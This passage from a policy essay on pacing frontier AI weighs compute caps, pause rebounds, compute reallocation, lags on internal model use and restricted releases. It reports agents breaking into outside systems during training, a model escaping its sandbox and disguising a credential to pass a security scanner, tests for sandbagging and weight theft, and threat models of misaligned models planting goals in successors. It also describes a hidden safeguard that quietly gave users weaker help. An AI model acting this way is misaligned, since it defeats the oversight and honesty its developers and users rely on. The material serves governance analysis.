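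Barnett did not weigh innovations by how much each one helped, so half the innovations may not account for half the progress. His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work inside companies, all of which would make a real cap more restrictive. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop hopeless ones sooner. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research even though it would be far below the compute used for frontier training. For now, Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His results help explain why the MIRI treaty also restricts research, since at least half of the innovations he studied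 would have fallen below its monitoring threshold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a very different view of how much compute matters. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while research compute also grew exponentially. They use the same growth equation for algorithms as Cunningham and colleagues, but with experiment compute as the only research input. This gives

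growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the returns parameter λ/β. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A cap on single training runs would still let the time horizon grow through experiments. With r at 1, freezing the size of training runs while experiment compute keeps growing would only lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14.

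As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory requires, but the increase slowed a little for the largest models. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that succeed at half of month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. OpenAI expected this slowdown for ordinary business reasons, but a legal limit on compute growth would have the same effect in the formula.

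All of this assumes that more labour, human or AI, cannot speed up algorithmic progress unless experiment compute also grows. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

The assumption greatly affects how much a cap would slow progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year and a regulator then freezes all research compute at its current level. If experiments are the only input, and λ and β are both 1, efficiency grows about 6.5-fold in five years. If AI does all the research and r is still 1, efficiency keeps tripling every year and grows 243-fold in five years, the same as without a freeze. METR's tentative finding that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the compute-only model, at least in its pure form. But a partly automated company still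 needs experiments, so actual growth would presumably fall between the two figures.

### Whether progress rebounds after a pause

The best-known objection to pausing is that progress would make up the lost time once the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. During a ban on large runs, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so the first run after the ban could use several years of advances in both. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such sudden jumps in capability, because developers would have much less time to examine each new system and fix its flaws.

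The table uses the earlier example of a company whose best model scores 100, gains two points a month and becomes dangerous at 130. The model reaches 110 in month 5, and a six-month pause begins. During the pause, the company's unused potential either doesn't grow, grows at half the usual rate or grows at the full usual rate. After the pause, the model gains four points a month until it catches up with that potential, except in the last row.

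| | Reaches 130 | Months of progress from 110 to 130 | Break-even value of a paused month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 15 | 10 | – |
| Pause, no overhang | month 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Pause, half overhang | month 18 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Pause, full overhang | month 16 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Pause, full overhang, one sudden jump | month 15 | 4 | 1 |

The last column compares a month of safety work during the pause with a month of safety work while models are improving. With half the possible overhang, the pause removes three months of work with improving models and adds six months with the old one. The pause is therefore worthwhile if safety researchers get at least half as much done in a paused month as in a month with improving models. With a full overhang and a sudden jump, it is worthwhile only if they learn more from the old model than from a series of new ones.

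*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that the rebound is a secondary effect of a pause, and that one should not assume it outweighs the delay without looking at the details. The table partly supports this, since the pause never makes 130 arrive earlier and delays it unless the overhang is complete and the company can use it all at once. But people who think safety research depends on access to the newest models could accept every number in the table and still oppose the pause.

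Past interruptions in other technologies only weakly support the objection. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion of such interruptions, includes the conclusion that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records partially rebounded after an interruption, but only briefly, and few people were working on them. Something similar may have happened to the US Navy between the world wars, though not to the other great powers' navies. These cases may be a poor guide to AI, where a ban on large training runs could leave chip production and most research untouched.

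The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. If governments stop only the largest runs, both chips and algorithms accumulate, which puts the company near the bottom of the table. The MIRI treaty would limit the overhang in algorithms by restricting research, but it lets existing chips stay in use and allows new ones under monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country that broke the agreement might therefore be able to move quickly.

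Governments could also lift a cap gradually. If the regulator in the example allowed only two points of progress a month after the pause, the model would reach 130 in month 21 however large the overhang was. Carlsmith prefers this kind of arrangement, in which restraint continues at each new level of capability and developers must meet a safety standard before going further. It protects against a rebound only while the arrangement holds, because nobody would raise the cap in steps if a treaty collapsed.

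### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their reinforcement learning (RL) in the summer of 2026, after agents under test broke into outside computer systems. Neither company used a compute threshold. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An agent can act in a computer environment during RL, so it may cause damage before training is finished.

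OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

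Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models and, briefly, its own tests of them. Most RL had resumed by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments remained off limits until staff reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

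Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the same time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two pauses, guesses that the model had finished training well before then. Public releases can therefore continue during a training pause, and customers may not notice the pause unless it delays the next model.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as labs taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay. On that view, two weeks could be enough. But each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough for it to resume.

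Nobody appears to have measured how the pauses affected the pace of progress. METR's trend for Anthropic steepened across models that finished training between July and October, a period that includes the company's pause, so the pause did not reverse the acceleration. It may still have slowed progress slightly. Losing two weeks of progress would lower a year's gain by about 4%, and METR's estimate of the speed-up is far too uncertain to show a change that small.

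## Moving computing power from research to customers and safety work

Compute reallocation means moving a company's compute from capability research to serving customers or to safety work, so that research slows while people get more use out of existing models. It also prevents a company that pauses one kind of training from using the freed chips for other research.

The most detailed plan is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project. Companies would regularly publish breakdowns of how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the breakdowns. The companies would then hold capability research below a fixed share of their total compute.

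### From a log of every job to a cap

The company first records every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Entries for research jobs also list the owner, the code and the data. Entries for customer use list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. The log also links jobs to each other, so a reviewer could trace a training run back to the agent that launched it.

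Companies own many kinds of chip, so they would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. But if research runs on new chips that each do the work of three H100s and the conversion counts them as two, the research share will look too low even though every log entry is accurate.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these purposes. Research with minimal effects on capabilities counts as non-capability research. The company lists idle chips separately, including spares, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use.

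The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) add that each report should include the conversion ratios, an estimate of its own error, and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. They would first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, and later move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as the company's financial disclosures.

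Larsen and Dean illustrate the final step, the reallocation itself, with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards the capability total, so that total falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers and seven to non-capability research. The other seven go to the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, but this only keeps up with the extra use, with classifier compute staying at about a fifth of customer compute. The company would serve customers with about two and a half times as much compute as before. Reallocation would probably speed up the spread of AI agents, along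 with any risks from using today's models more widely.

### What a one-year delay assumes

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027, tighter than the 20% in their example, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Any such estimate needs a date for when the explosion would happen without a cap. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, adopted a baseline in which it happens in 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the group and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

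The estimate also needs a model of how research depends on compute. In August, the AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to simulate a harsher limit that left 5% of compute for capability research. It assumed that the limit would begin when AI fully automated software engineering, and that results from safety research would help capability research as much as another 5% of compute would. It took the other parameters from the median forecasts of two of its members.

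A much simpler calculation also gives a delay of about a year. Suppose the explosion is 12 months away without a cap, and research output at any given level of capability is proportional to research compute. A cut from 66% to 15% is 4.4-fold, so with a fixed stock of chips, 12 months of progress would take 53. But companies keep buying chips, and 15% of a growing stock is a growing amount. If total compute grows g-fold a year and the cap cuts the research share by a factor of k, the company needs

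T = ln(1 + k × (g − 1)) / ln g

years to do the research it would otherwise have done in one.

| Growth of total compute | Delay with a 20% cap | Delay with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 months | 41 months |
| Doubles every year | 13 months | 17 months |
| Triples every year | 10 months | 13 months |

Better models would speed up research, but this doesn't change the result, because a company that progresses more slowly also gets those models later. The date of the explosion has only a modest effect on the length of the delay. If compute triples every year, a 15% cap delays an explosion that is six months away by about 10 months, and one that is two years away by about 15 months.

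The real delay could well be shorter. A company that has to give up three quarters of its research compute will drop its least promising experiments first, and its human researchers can work as many hours as before. If λ, the exponent that measures how strongly discovery responds to effort, is 0.5 instead of 1, a 4.4-fold cut in compute reduces research output only 2.1-fold, and the delay falls from 13 months to eight. Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied needed relatively little compute, which also suggests a shorter delay, since experiments like those would fit easily under a 15% cap.

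A comparison between countries gives a similar figure. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of compute saves the same amount of time, a 4.4-fold cut would set a lab back about seven months. ChinaTalk concludes that US labs could give up a lot of compute without losing much of their lead. By the same reasoning, though, a cap would delay dangerous capabilities less than its size suggests.

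Larsen, Dean and their colleague Eli Lifland see reallocation as a stopgap. Larsen and Dean think even a full year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as the MIRI treaty. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead.

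### Published safety work instead of a cap

The August version of the plan set minimums instead of a cap. Besides the 70% of compute for customers, companies would use about 25% for safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits, leaving 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost of the compute but share the benefits with all its competitors.

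Under this arrangement, regulators don't have to decide which research counts as safety, which the AI Futures Project expected them to find very difficult. But a company that has to publish its safety experiments won't want to run them on its most valuable code, so the results might be less informative about its real models. The group therefore suggested starting the minimum at 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if all of it went to capability research. The minimum would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was made public.

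The November plan calls for descriptions of a sample of projects, not their code and results. Companies could therefore do safety research on their real systems, but the whole plan depends on the classification that the August version was designed to avoid.

The rule on customer data also changed. The August version would have required companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The November version lets them train on customers' exchanges, but the compute that produced those exchanges counts towards the capability total. A ban is easier to understand, but the newer rule lets a company decide whether the data is worth part of its research allowance.

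### Moving resources only after a warning sign

IFP would move resources, including staff, only after automated research crossed a risk threshold. For IFP, spreading existing AI includes building specialised applications like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It also counts making society more resilient, for example to engineered viruses or cyberattacks, as safety work, alongside work on the models themselves.

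IFP has not set the thresholds. It leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability, how best to use the freed resources, and whether the government should influence that choice. Its first recommendation is that AI companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research. It also wants CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they do not know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if the government regulates badly.

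The choice between the two plans depends largely on how likely and how near an intelligence explosion is. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptical case. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from a growth model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, a cap from January 2027 would slow useful progress to delay an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway, while IFP's plan would do little harm.

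But if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is the start of an explosion, the government may have only months to agree on thresholds, write the rules and get companies to move their compute. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have, and the thresholds offer no protection until someone defines them.

Both plans could start with companies publishing verified breakdowns of how they use their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost no limit on research can work until companies do this, because otherwise they could do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors. The case for publishing the breakdowns is much stronger than the case for any particular cap. Companies could start now without accepting a cap, and the breakdowns would show within weeks how much compute a later limit would affect.

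### Work that serves both safety and capability

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is easy to support pacing and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for it. For moving computing power from research to customers and safety work, the hardest part to defend may be the line between capability research and everything else.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development from capability work. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work, which would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They also value outside access to models because it spreads power and informs the public about what models can do. They would drop the exemptions if people found them too hard to apply. They would rather count some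 harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

This caution could reduce safety research that needs the newest models. Training a model not to cheat on coding tests makes it safer, but may also make it a better programmer, so this training would probably count as capability research. If a company uses 10% of its compute for such work and has to stay under a 15% cap, it can keep all of that work only by cutting its other capability research to 5%. A company under competitive pressure might cut the safety work instead.

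A looser definition would have the opposite problem, because it could let capability research escape the cap. In the August simulation, safety research advanced capabilities a fifth as much as ordinary capability research did. At that rate, the 11% of non-capability research in the imaginary company would add only about two points to its capability total. But if all 11% were misclassified capability research, the true total would be 31%, and with compute tripling every year, the ten-month delay from a 20% cap would shrink to six months. Dean and Larsen list this kind of misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without any intent to deceive.

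### What customers give back to research

Customers pay for a company's models and also help improve them. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* describes a cycle in which use leads to better models and tools, which attract more use. The investment firm uses this cycle to argue that AI companies can stay profitable, but the cycle is also a reason to doubt that customer use and research are separate.

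Counting the compute behind customers' exchanges only partly solves this problem. The rule gives a company a strong reason to train on as little customer data as possible and to choose the most valuable exchanges. An hour of compute spent helping an expert with a difficult problem might produce much better training data than an average hour of research, yet both would count the same. Employees can also learn from customers' complaints which skills a model lacks. Companies could also generate large amounts of training data before the cap begins and save it for later, a weakness the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August.

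Revenue could have a larger effect. A company moving compute out of research in 2026 would easily find buyers for it. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. If the company spends the extra income on chips, its research allowance grows because the cap is a share of total compute. Research compute under a 15% cap returns to its original level once total compute has grown 4.4-fold, which takes 26 months if total compute doubles every year and 16 months if it triples.

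Serving more customers might not raise growth much. All the frontier companies would be selling more inference at once, which should push prices down. Customers also pay partly for the newest models, and investors may be less willing to pay for data centres if those models arrive more slowly. Companies currently put a lot of compute into research, which suggests that they expect it to earn more in the long run than selling the same compute to customers now.

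A regulator could prevent the rebound by lowering the cap as companies buy more chips. If total compute tripled every year, a 15% cap would have to fall to 5% after one year and below 2% after two to hold research compute constant. The August proposal instead adjusted the required shares based on how fast capabilities were rising, which would also account for improvements in algorithms.

The US might also gain from moving chips out of research. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and lists being able to run more AI workers across the economy as one of the main benefits of that lead.

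### Rivals among the customers

Some of the customers who get the extra compute may be AI developers. A company not covered by the rules could rent a capped company's model to write code, plan experiments and analyse results, and the log would record all of this as serving customers. If a tenth of customer compute in the example went to other developers' AI research, that would be about five points, equal to a quarter of the capped company's own capability total after the cut.

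A capped company could also benefit from such an arrangement by selling inference to an outside firm that uses it to create training data, then buying the data. The August ban on buying AI-generated data would cover this purchase, but probably not the purchase of a better training method from an outside firm. Dean and Larsen count both misclassification and the use of outside compute among the most worrying loopholes, and recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not using outside compute in this way.

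Foreign rivals can learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. ChinaTalk cites IFP's estimate that distillation gives Chinese labs about 6.5 months of progress, and suspects they gain more than that in total from following US companies. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives coding agents less protection, because customers can still see what the agents do.

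Moving computing power out of research would make US models cheaper and easier to access, but distillers would also have to wait longer for new models to copy. The delay probably matters more, since distillers need only a small fraction of the compute that serves customers. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for slowing US development even without China's agreement.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather limit which models a company may use internally than move its compute. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, say a compute cap is about equally good or slightly better, but they would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while a limit on internal use would have longer-lasting benefits. They think the two policies are close enough that they would back either one if it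 were clearly more feasible.

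## Rules on which models may do AI research inside a company

A company can train a new model without letting that model help build the next one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, be allowed to do AI research or assist with it. The company could still train whatever models it liked and sell each one immediately.

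The group also considered banning all AI help with AI research, or setting a ceiling that would let researchers use any model below a chosen capability score, however new. It thinks one country could keep such a ceiling constant only if the ceiling were fairly high, presumably because foreign rivals would otherwise overtake companies limited to weak models. A time lag doesn't require choosing a level, because the permitted models improve as the frontier does.

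### What a nine-month lag does to the feedback loop

A hypothetical company needs six months of research to build each new model if its researchers use model A. Each later model makes them 50% faster than the one before. The company finishes A in month 0, and the rule starts that day. A's predecessor is then exactly nine months old, so researchers may keep using it until A becomes available to them in month 9.

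| Model | No rule: finished and in research use | Nine-month lag: finished | Nine-month lag: may do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 0 | month 9 |
| B | month 6 | month 9 | month 18 |
| C | month 10 | month 15 | month 24 |
| D | month 12.7 | month 20 | month 29 |
| E | month 14.4 | month 24 | month 33 |
| F | month 15.6 | month 26.7 | month 35.7 |

Without the rule, each model takes a third less time than the last, and the company would finish all later models by month 18, however many there were. With the lag, the gaps between models still shrink, from nine months to under three, so the lag weakens the loop but doesn't end it. The lag delays model B by only three months but model F by 11. The AI Futures Project's own modelling shows the same pattern. In it, the lag allows faster progress at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones, than the group's minimum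 shares of compute for customers and safety work.

The delay to F depends heavily on the length of the lag. A three-month lag, roughly the upper end of what Amodei proposed in November, would delay F by less than five months.

The rule also has less effect if AI doesn't help research much. If each model made researchers only 10% faster than the last, a nine-month lag would delay F by less than four months. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

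The lag also delays when a misaligned model could influence its successor. If D is the first model able to insert its own goals into the next model's training unnoticed, it could first do so in month 12.7 without the rule and in month 29 with it. By then, staff have had nine months to examine D and have built E and F with help only from C and older models. But the rule gives D this opportunity in month 29 whether or not anyone has discovered that it is misaligned.

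A company could weaken the rule by running more copies of a permitted model. It could also keep training an old model, perhaps on the outputs of a new one, and claim that the old model finished training long ago. Regulators would probably have to count a model as new after any substantial further training.

### Public release before research use

With a nine-month lag, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes requiring public release first, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

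The argument is that a model powerful enough to take over would get its goals largely from the model that built it. Once the powerful model exists, it may be too late to stop its release. It might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. It is therefore better to intervene earlier, when the company hands its research over to a model.

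One objection is that internal use helps a company find out how well aligned its model is. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, but would rather see a new model used first where mistakes matter less than in AI research. That order might not be safer for every model, since one that helps people make weapons could do more harm if released to the public than if kept inside the company.

A public release also gives rival companies a better research assistant. The AI Futures Project says this is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models, and suggests that safeguards could stop customers from using them for frontier AI research. If both rules worked, nobody would use the newest model for frontier AI research until the lag ended. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes almost the opposite, a duty to let researchers at rival labs use any model that a company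 uses internally.

### Tests before internal use

A company can also make internal use depend on a test instead of a date. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, recommends that companies test models for scheming before using them internally and have safeguards in place to control them. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend.

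Anthropic introduced a test of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It had previously let staff use a new model once checks during training looked good. This time it kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen assessments. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, although the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them. Research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing the model into the agent tools.

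The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw from the model appeared only after the test, in monitored internal use. The company thinks the test put too little pressure on the model in long tasks, partly because its automated auditor struggles to fake a convincing long session. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a day. Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even at a rate of 0.01%, testers would need to check about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Anthropic still thinks the test was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

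OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff had been using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it broke out of its closed environment to post results publicly, and in another it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company suspended access.

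OpenAI restored limited access after it had:

- built new tests from the failures it had seen
- trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions
- added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it
- made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in that time. This is moderately reassuring, but the replay tested the safeguards against failures OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI itself decided what counted as good enough.

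Both companies learned the most by letting some people use the model for real work. A strict lag could delay this learning along with the danger, unless customers or safety researchers use the model for long tasks in the meantime.

### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out what a company should have in place as its AI takes over more of the research. Their recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Two of the four safeguards should be ready by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering:

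1. People at the company thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models. Otherwise a misaligned agent could falsify a safety experiment or plant dangerous goals in training data without anyone realising.
2. The company can detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.

The other two should be ready by the time AI agents can improve AI to catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with little compute and little human help:

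3. The company rapidly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
4. Its security is good enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software such as model weights.

Clymer and colleagues intend the two thresholds as tools for communication, not as automatic triggers. None of the safeguards explicitly limits the speed of research, but the first could do so in practice. If people must understand how each model came about, research cannot run much faster than they can follow it.

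Some companies may already have crossed the first threshold. A company crosses it when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If we make the simplest assumption, that output is proportional to staff numbers, this happens when agents more than double each person's output. In 2026 surveys, Anthropic's staff reported gains well above that. Even if they exaggerated a great deal, the true multiple could easily be above two. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began when they published would still have been preparing in 2026.

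### Anthropic's block on outside researchers

Anthropic has restricted its customers' AI research more tightly than its own. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 came with safeguards against work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, explains that the company was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

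At first the safeguard was hidden. Instead of refusing a request, Fable 5 would give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to its original wording, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build than a visible one, which has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses.

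Anthropic's own staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction, so that the lab with the best model must not use it for frontier AI work while everyone else may (Fortune, 2026). In the longer version of his post reproduced by Willison (2026), he argues that Anthropic's policy both advances the frontier and increases the company's power over others. He does not want to slow AI self-improvement, but thinks a company that does should start with itself.

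Howard claims that under his rule the frontier would "by definition" not advance. This seems wrong, because the second-best lab could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its best model, and another lab could overtake it the same way. The rule would narrow the gap between companies more reliably than it would slow them all.

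His complaint about the imbalance is stronger. If the aim is to slow frontier development, the company with the best model is the most important one to restrict. Anthropic's argument that other developers have weaker safeguards could justify treating them differently, but not leaving its own use unlimited. The 14-day wait that Anthropic began testing later in the year restricts its own capability research, but only briefly.

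### Ordinary coding, safety research and idle models

To apply any of these rules, someone has to decide what counts as AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier model development and other AI research is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. One reader commented there that Fable 5 had switched them to the older model while they were checking the math in a published machine-learning paper.

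Ordinary programming is also hard to classify. An engineer who speeds up the software that serves customers may also make experiments cheaper. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to sort such cases with practice. Auditors inside the company would have one advantage over Anthropic's classifiers, since they can ask what a project is for and see where the code is used.

Safety researchers rely heavily on coding agents, and their work often closely resembles capability research. After the release of Fable 5, several could not tell whether the hidden safeguard would affect them and hesitated to use the model at all. *Model access for third parties* notes that Anthropic has a programme that exempts vetted cybersecurity users from its safeguards, but its author could not recall an equivalent for AI research.

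In the example with models A to F, exempting safety research from the nine-month lag, so that the safety team may use each new model at once, raises the amount of safety research done before the company finishes F from 30 months of work to about 56, measured at the pace model A allows. This assumes that AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Without the exemption, the safety team gets exactly as much done as it would with no rule, because it has more months but weaker assistants. Work that AI cannot speed up, such as negotiating a treaty, gains 11 months from the rule with or without the exemption.

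The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. As a compromise, it suggests allowing safety research with new models only within the published safety allocation from its August plan. Exempting testing would also be risky, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

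Because of the lag, a company also owns models far better than those its researchers may use. When the company in the example finishes F, its researchers are still working with C. If the government abolished the rule that day, research would immediately speed up 3.4-fold, which is another form of overhang. Shortening the lag one month at a time would make the speedup more gradual. Under the rule, the company could still sell access to the newer models, and that income might make the restriction easier to accept.

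Some models may be too dangerous to sell or use internally. The AI Futures Project points out that such a model might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to use it. A rule on internal use would do little about that model, so the company would have to stop before training it.

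## Delaying or restricting public release

After a company finishes a model, it must decide who outside the company gets access, which functions they may use, when access begins and what safeguards apply.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January that is very good at finding flaws in software. With a plain delay, nobody outside the company gets it until June. With a staged release, 50 firms get it in January, paying subscribers in March and everyone in June. With vetted access, only security teams that prove who they are can use the full model. With a reduced public version, everyone can use the model in January, but it refuses to write hacking tools or passes such requests to a weaker model. A delay or staged release eventually ends, while vetted access and a reduced version can last indefinitely. In all four cases the company can use the full model itself from January, so the internal-public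 gap (the difference in capability between its best internal model and the best public one) can grow.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project. When Anthropic announced the model in early April, it gave access only to selected partners. It said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

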